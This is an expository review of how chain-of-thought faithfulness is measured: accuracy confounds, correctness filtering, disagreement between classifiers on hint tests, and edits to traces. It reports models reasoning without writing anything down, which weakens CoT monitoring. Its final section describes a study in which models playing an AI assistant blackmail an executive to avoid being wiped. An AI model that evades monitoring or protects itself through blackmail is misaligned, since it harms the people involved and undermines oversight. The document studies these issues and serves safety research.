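Two students who each get 95% on an exam must agree on at least 90% of the answers. This agreement doesn't show that they used the same method, let alone that one copied the other. Shared wrong answers would be stronger evidence of copying. Similarly, when a model gives the correct answer both with and without a trace, the match is weak evidence of how it reached the answer. It may have recalled the answer in one case and calculated it in the other.

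Bentham and colleagues give another reason to treat the correlation as an artefact. Strong models often write reasoning that seems convincing to people. If the score were valid, and higher accuracy really meant less faithful traces, models would have to reason differently from people wherever they did a task well, even though they write down human-like steps. Bentham and colleagues think a simple correlation is too little evidence for such a sweeping claim.

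The other explanation is that capable models rely less on the text, and the score correctly reflects this. Lanham and colleagues hypothesized this about larger models. They also found that on four of the eight tasks, the model size with the highest text dependence was the one that gained the most accuracy from a trace. This would be expected if the score measures reliance, but it is only modest support, because a larger gain in accuracy also forces more answers to change.

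The dispute affects whether it is right to correct for accuracy. Suppose training makes a model better at working out answers internally, so its accuracy without a trace rises and it stops using the text. The higher accuracy is then part of how reliance fell, and correcting for it would remove some of the real fall in reliance. But if the model uses its trace as much as before and gets more answers right both with and without it, the correction is appropriate. Either model could produce the same accuracies and same-answer rate.

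Telling the two explanations apart requires evidence about what happens inside the model. Bentham and colleagues suggest that future work use causal tracing, a method for finding which parts of a network an output depends on. Researchers would locate the parameters that hold the information in one written step, alter them, and check whether the model can still answer. They would then alter random parameters for comparison. If altering the located parameters did more damage, the model would be relying on the information in that step, even when it could answer without writing it down.

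In *Reasoning Theater*, probes of models' internal activations could find the answer early in the reasoning, and this result was stronger for larger models. This supports a real fall in reliance on the text, because probing doesn't involve counting matching answers. But finding the answer early doesn't prove that the model's final answer is independent of the text it writes afterwards.

### Solving problems without visible reasoning

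The second explanation depends on models being able to do more without writing out their reasoning, and by late 2026 there is strong evidence that they can. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before their release, now tracks this ability. AISI reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening.

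Its researchers gave models maths problems and measured how hard a problem they could solve without writing out any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026) reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best earlier model managed only problems estimated to take the same student about six minutes.

Research from OpenAI suggests why this is happening. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that a model's ability to reason without a trace improves as the base model's perplexity falls. The base model is the model before further training turns it into an assistant, and perplexity measures how badly it predicts text. Some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability, which the researchers call an imperfect proxy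 for how hard a model is to monitor.

A forum post by draganover (2026), *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It also cites reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, allowing more computation before each word. If better text prediction brings better unwritten reasoning, the need for a trace should keep falling as developers improve their base models, even if none of them aims for this.

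These findings make it hard to dismiss the correlation as just an artefact. Suppose a model gets 20% of a set of hard problems right without a trace and 90% right with one. Its same-answer rate can be at most 30%. If a later model gets 80% right without a trace and still gets 90% right with one, the limit rises to 90%. A large rise in the rate would then reflect a real fall in reliance on the text, because the later model can solve many of the problems without the trace that the earlier model needed.

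But this evidence concerns what models can do without a trace, and a model that can solve a problem without one may still use its written working when it has it. People often do long multiplication on paper and copy the answer from there, even when they could do it mentally. The evidence also doesn't make the score more useful on easy benchmarks. A model that gets 98% right both with and without the trace must give the same answer at least 96% of the time, so the score can reveal very little about whether the text matters.

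### Are smaller models more faithful?

Three well-known conclusions are based on scores of this kind, and accuracy affects each of them differently. The best known is that smaller models reason more faithfully. The Llama 2 results can be used to check this because they include both accuracies and same-answer rates for three model sizes. The table below applies the chance correction to the results with the options in their original order. It leaves out TruthfulQA, where the correct option is always A, so a habit of choosing A can be mistaken for knowledge.

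| Task | Same-answer rate, 7B (%) | 13B (%) | 70B (%) | Corrected score, 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | 45.7 | 40.2 | 39.4 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| LogiQA | 51.8 | 51.8 | 57.9 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| MMLU | 59.0 | 63.1 | 56.6 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| HellaSwag | 55.3 | 60.3 | 69.0 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| OpenBookQA | 62.0 | 67.2 | 73.8 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| ARC-Challenge | 66.6 | 70.9 | 76.4 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
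| ARC-Easy | 75.9 | 82.9 | 91.9 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Average | 59.5 | 62.3 | 66.4 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

The average same-answer rate rises by about seven points from the smallest model to the largest, but the average corrected score doesn't rise. The corrected score goes up on four tasks and down on three. On this evidence, the apparent fall in faithfulness with size is about what the improvement in accuracy alone would produce.

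Comparing models at similar accuracy leads to the same conclusion. The 7-billion-parameter model got 75.4% of ARC-Easy questions right without a trace and 72.8% with one. The 70-billion-parameter model got 75.2% and 74.2% on OpenBookQA. Their same-answer rates were also close, at 75.9% and 73.8%, despite the tenfold difference in size.

The corrected scores also look more like a measure of reliance than the raw rates do. For the 70-billion-parameter model, five of the seven tasks score between 0.38 and 0.46, even though its accuracy with a trace on those tasks ranges from 42% to 92%. The other two tasks, MMLU and AQuA, score lower, and on both the trace improved accuracy by more than nine points. A change in accuracy that large means that some answers changed, but this can't fully explain the low scores, because the trace lowered accuracy on HellaSwag by nine points and the score there is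 still 0.40.

The results with reordered options complicate this. On ARC-Challenge, the corrected score rises from 0.24 to 0.30 to 0.36 as the model grows, and on ARC-Easy from 0.26 to 0.28 to 0.34. On AQuA it stays close to zero at all three sizes. The smaller models' tendency to favour certain answer letters may have hidden a real trend in the main results. Alternatively, reordering may disrupt the smaller models more, which would lower their scores whether or not they used the trace.

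The Llama 2 results neither clearly show nor rule out that smaller models rely more on their text once accuracy is taken into account. A proper test would match the models' accuracy without a trace, for example by giving larger models longer sums, and would compare each model's direct answers with the variation between its own traces. Lanham and colleagues controlled difficulty in their addition experiment, but they compared models on the same sums, so the larger models were still more accurate.

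Their practical advice was to consider a smaller model when faithful reasoning matters. Someone who follows it may get a model that depends more on its trace, which could help anyone monitoring it. But they will probably also get more wrong answers, and the scores don't show that the trace describes the model's reasoning any better.

### Does splitting up a question make reasoning more faithful?

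Radhakrishnan and colleagues' evidence for this was that a planted mistake changed the answer to 33.6% of questions when the model used separate subquestions, compared with 9.6% when it used an ordinary chain of thought.

Accuracy probably doesn't explain all of the difference. When the model answers each subquestion without seeing the others, it has fewer chances to notice an error and correct it using the rest of the problem. The method also makes later steps depend on earlier text by design. But Lanham and colleagues point out that such methods may still be open to problems like post-hoc reasoning.

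Knowing how much of the 24-point gap comes from this design would require each method's accuracy before and after the mistake. A method that is right 95% of the time in both cases can change its answer on at most 10% of questions, while one that is right 80% of the time can change it on up to 40%, so a less accurate method can look much more faithful.

We would also need to know how often each method's answers change between runs when nobody plants a mistake. Suppose two ordinary chain-of-thought runs differed on 5% of questions and two runs with subquestions differed on 20%. Subtracting these invented figures from the measured rates would leave 4.6 points for the ordinary chain and 13.6 for the subquestions. Splitting up the question would still increase text dependence, but by 9 points instead of 24. A more careful comparison would use only questions that both methods first answered correctly,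 although this filtering can introduce its own bias.

### Does fine-tuning make reasoning less faithful?

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a particular task. In *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on two sets of medical exam questions, a set of common-sense reading questions and the maths word problems in GSM8K. Except in GSM8K, the training examples contained questions and answers but no reasoning.

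They then cut each trace after 25%, 50% or 75% of its steps and counted how often the answer still matched the answer from the full trace. In a second test, they replaced the later steps with filler, and in a third they paraphrased them. They report that fine-tuning reduced faithfulness on average across the four datasets, especially when they trained smaller models on tasks that need little reasoning.

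Disguised accuracy in its simplest form doesn't explain this result. Fine-tuning often lowered accuracy with a trace, and on GSM8K it did so for all three models. If more accurate models always looked less faithful, these models should have looked more faithful after fine-tuning. But how often the answers with and without a trace match also depends on accuracy without a trace, which can rise when a model is trained to give bare answers. Suppose training raised accuracy without a trace from 50% to 60% and lowered accuracy with one from 80% to 70%. On four-option questions, the match rate expected by chance would rise only from 43% to 46%, but the highest possible rate would rise from 70% to 90%.

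In that case, the model would have less to gain from its trace, and a higher match rate could reflect a real fall in reliance. But Lobo and colleagues found that the fine-tuned Llama model often failed to write good reasoning. If its traces had become short or lacked useful content, the answer would stay the same because cutting them would remove very little.

Accuracy should affect the paraphrasing test in the opposite direction. In the truncation and filler tests, a matching answer counts against faithfulness, but in the paraphrasing test it counts in favour. A model that is right 95% of the time before and after any edit must give matching answers at least 90% of the time in all three tests. It would look unfaithful in two and faithful in the third only because it is accurate. Averaging the tests wouldn't cancel the effect, because its size depends on how accurate the model is after each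 kind of edit.

Lobo and colleagues also score individual traces by the first point at which the model's answer matches its final one. Chance matches are a bigger problem for this score. If a model guessed among four options after each of the first three steps and worked out its answer only at the fourth, there would be a 58% chance that at least one guess matched the final answer. The score would then count the steps after the first match as unnecessary, even though the model needed all of them.

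To show that fine-tuning itself reduces reliance on the text, researchers would need to report accuracy at every cut, before and after training, and correct the match rates for chance. They would also need to compare traces of similar length and quality. GSM8K would be a good place to start because its answers are numbers, so two wrong answers rarely match by chance. It was the only dataset where the models trained on written reasoning, so the experiment would also need a second version of each model, trained on the same problems without the reasoning.

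## How do filtering for correct answers and the scoring rule change the result?

Since accuracy distorts these scores, one remedy is to score only the questions that a model initially answered correctly. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, does this in a hint test, which adds a cue favouring one answer and checks whether a model that follows the cue mentions it. If a model that was right without the hint then gives the hinted wrong answer, researchers can attribute the error to the hint rather than to a mistake the model would have made anyway.

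The questions a model gets right aren't a random sample. They tend to be easier, and the model may handle them differently, so a score based only on them doesn't describe the model's reasoning in general. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) works out how much this filtering changes the score.

### The size of the gap

Let *C* now be 1 if the model's original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let *A* be 1 if the model responds to an edit as expected, for example by giving the answer that follows from a changed number, and 0 otherwise. The score on all questions is the average of *A*, written E[*A*]. The score on correctly answered questions is E[*AC*]/E[*C*], because *AC* is 1 only when the model does both. Subtracting one from the other gives

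gap = E[*AC*]/E[*C*] − E[*A*] = (E[*AC*] − E[*A*]E[*C*])/E[*C*] = Cov(*A*, *C*)/P(*C* = 1).

The filter raises the score if the model tends to respond as expected on the same questions that it gets right, and lowers it if the opposite holds. This is pure algebra, so it makes no assumptions about how the model works. An equivalent form is easier to use:

gap = P(*C* = 0) × (score on correct answers − score on incorrect answers).

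Suppose a model gets 40% of the questions wrong, and its score on the intervention test is 60% for the questions it answered correctly and 35% for the rest. Filtering for correct answers raises the overall score from 50% to 60%. This 10-point increase is the share of questions removed (0.4) times the 25-point difference between the two groups. The filter can never change a score by more than the share of questions it removes. That is at most five points at 95% accuracy, but it could be most of the scale on a hard benchmark.

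Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash hints on graduate-level science questions. Filtering out questions the model couldn't reliably answer roughly halved how often it followed hints that it had to work out by calculation, but made almost no difference for simple hints that stated the answer. The effect of a filter can therefore differ even between two versions of one test on the same model.

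### Difficulty and shortcuts

Pan and Pan describe two ways for a gap to arise. One is question difficulty, which can make a model less likely both to answer correctly and to respond to an edit as expected. Suppose half the questions are easy, and on these the model is right 90% of the time and responds as expected 80% of the time. On the hard half, the figures are 30% and 40%. The score on all questions is 60%. Three quarters of the correct answers come from the easy half, so filtering for correct answers raises the score to 70%, even though correctness and response are unrelated within each half.

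Shortcuts can produce a gap even when every question is equally difficult. A shortcut is any route to the answer that bypasses the written reasoning, such as a remembered answer or a cue in the prompt. In an invented example, a model uses its written reasoning on half of the questions and, independently, has a shortcut on half. It answers correctly whenever it uses its reasoning, has a shortcut, or both.

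| How the model answers | Questions | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the text, has a shortcut | 100 | 100 |
| Uses the text, has no shortcut | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the text, has a shortcut | 100 | 100 |
| Ignores the text, has no shortcut | 100 | 0 |

The model uses its text on 200 of all 400 questions (50%), but on 200 of the 300 it answers correctly (67%). The filter also creates a link between text use and shortcuts. Among the correct answers, the model always used its text when it had no shortcut, but only 50% of the time when it had one. Statisticians call this collider bias, and it can appear whenever someone selects cases by an outcome that two separate causes affect.

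The bias can also go the other way. If long written working often led to wrong answers, the four rows might have 60, 20, 100 and 0 correct answers. The model would then have used its text for only 80 of the 180 correct answers, or 44%.

In principle, filtering for correct answers can even reverse the ranking of two models by how much they rely on their text. In one of Pan and Pan's simulated cases, a model that relies on its text 45% of the time scores 50% after filtering, while one that relies on it 70% of the time scores 31%. But the parameters imply that the first model is right on about 80% of questions and the second on only 2.5%, and few people would compare two such models on one benchmark. Reversals almost disappeared when the simulation let written reasoning succeed without a shortcut 10% of the time instead of 0.1%.

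### The experiment on arithmetic problems

To measure the gap on real models, the experimenters needed to know the right response to every edit. They generated arithmetic problems in which each value depends on earlier ones. For example, a problem might define S1 as 4 + 5, S2 as S1 × 3 and S3 as S2 − 7, which makes the answer 20. If an edit replaces the second line with "S2 = 12 (given)", the answer becomes 5. A program computes both answers, so the experimenters could score the model's response to the edit even when it had got the original problem wrong.

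| Model | Problems | Correct on originals (%) | Score, all problems (%) | Score, originals correct (%) | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5 | 50.7 | 58.1 | +7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 300 | 48.3 | 52.7 | 58.6 | +6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 200 | 66.5 | 55.5 | 57.9 | +2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0 | 44.0 | 45.6 | +1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

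All four models score higher after filtering for correct answers. The gap is statistically significant for GLM-5.3 and barely significant for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.046). The effect is clear when the four models are pooled, with the odds of the expected response 1.7 times as high when the original answer was correct. The filter also moves DeepSeek-V4-Pro from first place to third, but the new order means little because the top three filtered scores are within a point of each other.

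GLM-5.3 got 299 problems right in both versions, 216 only in the original, 208 only in the edited version and 277 in neither. It therefore responded as expected on 58% of the problems it got right in the original and 43% of the others. The filter removes those others, which are 48.5% of the problems, and so raises the rate by 7.4 points (15.2 × 0.485).

The experimenters counted missing answers as failures, but this made little difference. Leaving them out reduced the GLM-5.3 gap only to 7.1 points and the GLM-5.2 gap from 1.6 points to 0.9.

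Pan and Pan then grouped the problems by how many operations an experimenter could edit, as a rough measure of difficulty. For GLM-5.3, differences between these groups account for 42.8% of the gap, or 3.1 of the 7.4 points. The other 4.2 points remain among problems with the same operation count. The share falls to 26.6% when the problems are grouped by how far the edit moved the correct answer. Neither percentage shows how much of the gap was caused by difficulty.

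The problems also contained a planted value, which the model could copy as a shortcut. A detector found no copying in the main runs, but it can't detect a model that silently copies a correct value, and 72% of the planted values were correct. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the shortcut explanation, but it provides no evidence for it. A simplified model of the shortcut predicted gaps of 12 to 56 points, far above those observed.

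In a smaller follow-up, the experimenters told models to rely on a stated value that was wrong. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so all 12 times. In at least one case, it derived the correct answer in its trace but then gave the planted one. A filter for correct answers would discard this very clear mismatch between trace and answer.

### What the edited problems measure

A more basic problem is that the experiment never edits the model's reasoning, although Pan and Pan define *A* as the response to such an edit. Instead, they change a line in the problem statement, present the result as a separate task and let the model solve it from scratch. The "faithfulness" score is the share of these changed problems that the model gets right, so it is accuracy on another set of problems.

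The score doesn't measure text dependence, let alone faithfulness. A model could score 100% even if it worked out every answer internally and then wrote steps that had no effect on the answer. If a model followed its written steps exactly but made an arithmetic error in them, it would score zero on that problem.

The experiment does show that a model that solves one version of a problem is more likely to solve the other. As with the same-answer rate, shared difficulty could explain this, because the two versions have most of their lines in common. Shared difficulty could also account for much of the unexplained 4.2 points, since a count of operations doesn't capture everything that makes a problem hard.

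Operation count is also a poor guide to the difficulty of the edited problems. GLM-5.3's accuracy on the originals falls steadily from 75% with one editable operation to 30% with eleven. On the edited versions, it falls from 92% with one operation to 32% with seven, then rises to 55% with eleven. Supplying a value in the middle of a long problem can make the lines before it irrelevant, so the edited problem may be shorter and easier.

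Some of the errors are hard to explain as failures of arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved only 61% of the original problems that had one editable operation, but in another test it solved all ten logic circuits of 300 gates each. Qwen3.8-Max solved all 20 of its original problems but only 12 of the edited ones. The planted values may have confused the models, or the models may have read "(given)" differently from the scoring program. The experimenters included a control condition that changed the problem without changing its answer, but they don't report its results for each model. Those results would help separate ordinary errors from failures to accept the new value.

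The identity holds for any score, so none of this affects it. But the 7.4-point gap doesn't estimate the bias in tests that edit a model's own trace, where the gap could be negative. If text dependence is higher on harder questions within a task, as it was on the harder tasks in the 2023 study, keeping only correct answers would lower the score.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring all traces whenever the right response to an edit is known. This avoids the selection problem but makes the score harder to interpret, because a model that faithfully follows an edited trace may still reach the wrong answer if the trace already contained an error. Testing only whether the answer changed would avoid penalizing that model, but it would also count random changes. Reporting accuracy and separate scores for correct and incorrect answers would let readers calculate the gap. It would also keep the errors in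 the results, and these are often what someone reading a trace most wants to understand.

### Other ways of choosing questions

Most of the tests described so far don't filter for correctness. Pan and Pan reviewed 18 papers and found that Lanham, Radhakrishnan and Bentham and their colleagues all calculate their main scores on correct and incorrect answers together. Some specific analyses score only correct answers, such as work by Arcuschin and colleagues on shortcuts in competition maths. Several other papers select questions by the model's behaviour, which changes the population in a different way.

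In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) train a model to forget the content of a written step and check whether its answer without a trace changes. They keep only questions that the model answers the same way with and without a trace, because they argue that only then can one be confident that the same reasoning produced both answers. But matching answers are only weak evidence of shared reasoning, and the rule removes the questions with the most obvious text dependence, those on which writing a trace changed the answer.

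Tutek and colleagues compared their method, which makes a model forget a reasoning step, with the older method of adding a mistake to the trace. They ran both tests only on questions that the model answered the same way with or without reasoning text. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting a step changed the answer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on 40% of these questions, while adding a mistake changed it on only 16%. They suggest that tests that edit the text may underestimate faithfulness, but the 16% may partly reflect their choice of questions.

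Hint tests usually keep only questions on which the model's answer changed when the hint was added. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, point out that models switch answers 1–5% of the time without any hint. Suppose a hinted model switches to the suggested option on 10% of questions, and one of those ten percentage points is due to chance. The hint would then have had no influence in a tenth of the selected cases, but a trace that correctly leaves out the hint would still count as unfaithful.

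The rule also selects different questions for each model. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models with six types of hint. On average, hints switched MiniMax-M2.5 to the suggested answer 20.2% of the time and Qwen3.5-27B 44.6% of the time. Qwen's score therefore includes many questions on which the hint would not have changed MiniMax's answer. A difference between the two scores could come from the questions as well as from how openly the models report a hint.

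Researchers sometimes apply several filters in a row. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) start with cases in which a hint changed the answer and keep those whose trace doesn't mention the hint. They then apply Tutek and colleagues' method, which requires the model to give the same answer with and without the trace. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, at least half of the remaining traces count as faithful on every task. This supports their point that a trace can omit a hint and still matter to the answer, but the figure applies only to cases that passed all three filters. For one combination of model, task and hint, the filters left no cases.

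### How the classifier changes the ranking

Different classifiers can give different results on the same traces. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young applied three automatic classifiers to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed a model's answer. The first searches for set phrases, such as those referring to what the professor said. The second, the pipeline, starts with the same search and sends any trace without a match to three language models, which decide by majority vote. The third uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to judge every trace.

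The phrase search rated 74.4% of the traces faithful, the pipeline 82.6% and Sonnet 69.7%. The first figure is uncertain, because the paper's own breakdown by hint type averages about 82%. The results for the other two classifiers are consistent across the tables, and they rank several models very differently:

| Model | Pipeline (%) | Pipeline rank | Sonnet (%) | Sonnet rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
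| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9 | 1 | 68.3 | 7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6 | 2 | 89.9 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7 | 5 | 84.9 | 2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9 | 9 | 81.0 | 3 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1 | 12 | 39.7 | 12 |

The two classifiers agree on much of the order of the 12 models, with a rank correlation of 0.67, but one ranks Qwen as the most faithful and the other ranks DeepSeek first.

The pipeline's and Sonnet's ratings differ most for hints that attribute an answer to a Stanford professor. The pipeline rated 97.3% of these traces faithful, while Sonnet rated 53.9% faithful. The pipeline alone accepted 883 traces, and Sonnet alone accepted two. A typical disputed trace includes the professor's suggestion of B, an analysis of the question and a statement that the analysis also leads to B. The phrase search accepts such a trace because it mentions the professor, but Sonnet rejects it because it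 doesn't give the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer.

The language models in the pipeline had the same instructions as Sonnet, to check whether the answer depended on the hint. But they never received traces that had already passed the phrase search, so much of the disagreement comes from that search. The phrase search also explains most of Qwen's fall, since Sonnet rated only 24.2% of Qwen's traces with a professor hint as faithful.

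Young considers both readings defensible. The selection rule somewhat supports Sonnet's reading here, because the model chose B only after seeing the professor's opinion. If the switch wasn't due to chance, a trace that attributes B to independent analysis is misleading, even though it mentions the professor. Sonnet isn't always stricter than the pipeline, though. With hints hidden in the question's metadata, it accepted vague phrases that the pipeline rejected, and it gave the higher score overall.

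These choices make it risky to compare scores from different papers. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. Chua and Evans found 59% for the same model, with a professor hint and a judge that required the trace to describe the hint's effect on the answer. Young found 74.8% with Sonnet as the classifier and 94.8% with the pipeline. The hints and model version may also have differed, so the classifier may not explain the whole range.

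Young recommends reporting results from at least two classifiers. That would reveal disagreements like these but wouldn't settle which classifier is right, and the study has no human labels to check them against. Zaman and Srivastava compared their judge with their own labels and found 80% agreement. If such a judge mislabeled 20% of the responses that acknowledged a hint and 20% of those that didn't, it would give a model that acknowledged hints 90% of the time a score of 74%, and one that did so 60% of the time a score of 56%, shrinking a real difference of 30 points to 18.

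## Do edited traces still show how the model reasons?

Careful choices of questions and scoring rules don't help much if the edit makes the model behave unusually. In the Huhulian example, the experimenters changed 24% to 20% in a trace the model had written correctly. A capable model rarely miscopies a number from the question, so it would seldom produce a trace like the edited one. If the answer changes, the model may have followed the text as it normally does, or the strange step may have confused it. If the answer stays the same, the model may never have needed the text, or it may have worked around an obvious error.

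*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes on-policy from off-policy edits. A model's policy is the set of probabilities it assigns to everything it might write next. An edit is on-policy if the model could plausibly have written that text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. This is separate from whether the text is true, since a true sentence may not fit what came before and the model may often make a particular mistake.

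### Deleting pixels and words

Researchers had already met this problem when testing explanations of image classifiers. These explanations rank pixels by how much they matter to the classifier's decision. Researchers commonly checked a ranking by deleting the top pixels and measuring how far accuracy fell.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed that much of this fall can happen because the network has never seen inputs damaged in this way, rather than because information was lost. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in photographs with an average colour, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. They then trained new networks on photographs damaged in the same way, and these got 63.53% right, which showed that most of the useful information had survived in the remaining pixels.

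Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that retraining produces a different network from the one researchers wanted to explain. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias in their test, related to how blurry a ranking is.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this argument needed to be stronger. They argue that if someone replaces part of an input and a trained model's prediction changes, the replacement clearly caused the change. How the model would have behaved if it had been trained on such inputs is a question about a different model. Their own objection is that the resulting explanation misleads people about what it describes.

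Hase and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to classify single words as positive or negative. To find out how much a word matters, researchers replace it with a blank marker. That marker never appeared in training, so the model's prediction for it depends largely on the model's random initial weights and its designers' settings. The score therefore compares the prediction for the word with a nearly arbitrary one, while readers assume that the score reflects what the model learned from data. Hase and colleagues recommend training the model on inputs with most of the words removed, which lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

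Their distinction also applies to chains of thought. If an edit changes the answer, then the answer did depend on the text, however odd the edit was. But researchers can't safely infer from this how the model reasons over traces it wrote itself, because its reaction to the edit may not be its usual one. The remedy applies less well. A model trained on cut or corrupted traces would learn to handle them, and this could change the dependence that researchers wanted to measure.

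### Dots, cuts and borrowed mistakes

In the early answering test, the end of a full trace is a natural place to ask for an answer, because the trace usually finishes by stating one. A trace cut off after "30% of Huhulians own at least one television" stops where the model would normally keep writing, so the model may have to guess, and a guess that differs from the final answer raises the AOC. An empty trace was less of a problem in 2023, when models often answered questions directly. For a reasoning model trained to write at length first, an empty trace may be as unusual as one cut off in the middle.

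The adding-mistakes test can overstate or understate how much a model relies on its written reasoning. A different model wrote the mistakes, and Lanham and colleagues limited each one to 30 tokens, so a longer sentence would have been cut off. The AOC falls if the tested model ignores or corrects such a step and rises if the step confuses it. The AOC alone doesn't show which happened more often.

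Tests that use rows of dots are more likely to understate a gain from extra computation than to overstate it. Lanham and colleagues suspected that the unfamiliar dots had lowered accuracy on some tasks, which could cancel out such a gain. The lack of improvement is therefore weaker evidence against hidden computation than it first seems.

Their paraphrasing test is somewhat reassuring. Accuracy hardly changed, so unfamiliar wording alone evidently didn't affect the 2023 model much. But the paraphrases kept the original content, so they don't show how the model responds to a step it would never have taken.

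A closer control would have the model that writes the mistakes also paraphrase each sentence, under the same length limit. If the answer changed after 20% of the mistakes and 12% of the paraphrases, only eight percentage points would be attributable to the mistakes. The rest would be due to wording that isn't the tested model's own or to ordinary variation between runs.

### How models react to text they didn't write

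There is direct evidence that models process their own text differently. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured the entropy of models' predictions, which is

*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

summed over every possible next token, where *p* is the token's probability. Entropy is close to zero when a model is almost certain what comes next and higher when many continuations seem plausible.

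Five chat models answered the same 20 prompts. Each model then read all five sets of answers, presented as if it had written them. Every model predicted most confidently (had its lowest entropy) on its own answers, so the result can't be explained by one model's writing being more predictable than another's. Overall, G. and Lindsey report that entropy was three to four times lower on a model's own text than on other text. A version of Llama without chat training showed almost no difference.

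They traced part of the effect to an internal signal of how surprising the latest token was. When they strengthened that signal, the model's next prediction became less certain. A foreign sentence can therefore make a model less sure of what to write next, whatever the sentence says, and a less certain model is more likely to reach a different answer by chance.

Whether text is foreign to a model depends on the context as well as on the author. When G. and Lindsey asked a model about haggis, it wrote "Haggis is" itself. When they asked for an essay on any food and started the reply with those words, the model's entropy was higher. They conclude that a model's behaviour after someone else starts its reply differs from its natural behaviour.

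These were short answers from older chat models, and higher entropy doesn't necessarily lead to a different answer. The trend with size could still matter for the 2023 tests, since the gap was almost absent in models of about 2 billion parameters and largest in those of about 70 billion. If the same holds for reasoning traces, a planted mistake would disturb large models more than small ones, and a comparison of their adding-mistakes scores would partly measure that difference.

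### Inserting doubts into a blackmail plan

Macar and colleagues tested how much this matters for a decision. In their main scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that Kyle, an executive, is having an affair and will wipe Alex at 5pm. Models sometimes respond by threatening to reveal the affair. Macar and colleagues studied the scenario with four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3, and collected 20 blackmail traces from each.

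They then inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as ones expressing doubt, raising an ethical concern or suggesting a pause. They did the same in a whistleblowing scenario. Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning that they were handwritten, taken from other models' traces, or taken from the same model's traces in a different context. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those that expressed the intended meaning. A separate program compared meanings by turning each sentence into a list of numbers, with similar lists for sentences with similar meanings.

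Most of the off-policy sentences had almost no effect on how often the model chose blackmail or whistleblowing. The resampled sentences had larger effects, and in some cases they eliminated the behaviour completely. The main experiment used the five positions in each trace where resampling had most affected the outcome, but randomly chosen positions gave a similar pattern. An experimenter using only handwritten sentences could easily have concluded that the written reasoning hardly influenced the decision.

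Sentences the model had written in other contexts had about as little effect as the handwritten ones. Matching the model's style is evidently not enough to make an edit work, and the sentence also has to fit its place in the trace.

Macar and colleagues also compared the 128 characters before each insertion with the 128 after it, and recorded whether the model ignored the inserted sentence, acknowledged it without changing its plan, or changed its plan. They repeated this on problems from a maths benchmark. The table omits the cases where the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan, which make up the rest of each 100%.

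| Inserted sentence | Blackmail: no effect (%) | Blackmail: plan changed (%) | Whistleblowing: no effect (%) | Whistleblowing: plan changed (%) | Maths: no effect (%) | Maths: plan changed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| From another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
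| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

Off-policy and resampled sentences differ much less in their immediate effects than in their effects on the final decision. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored about a quarter of the off-policy sentences and 11.4% of the resampled ones, but it changed its plan almost equally often after either kind. Most off-policy sentences therefore had some immediate effect, yet they barely changed the final decision. The model may have returned to its original plan later in the trace.

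The measure of plan changes may also be too generous. Traces often move from one idea to the next, and the table has no baseline for places where nobody inserted anything. The measure also counts changes in the wrong direction. In one published example, after a handwritten sentence expressing doubt about the approach, the model moves from thinking about Kyle's passcode to exploiting his affair.

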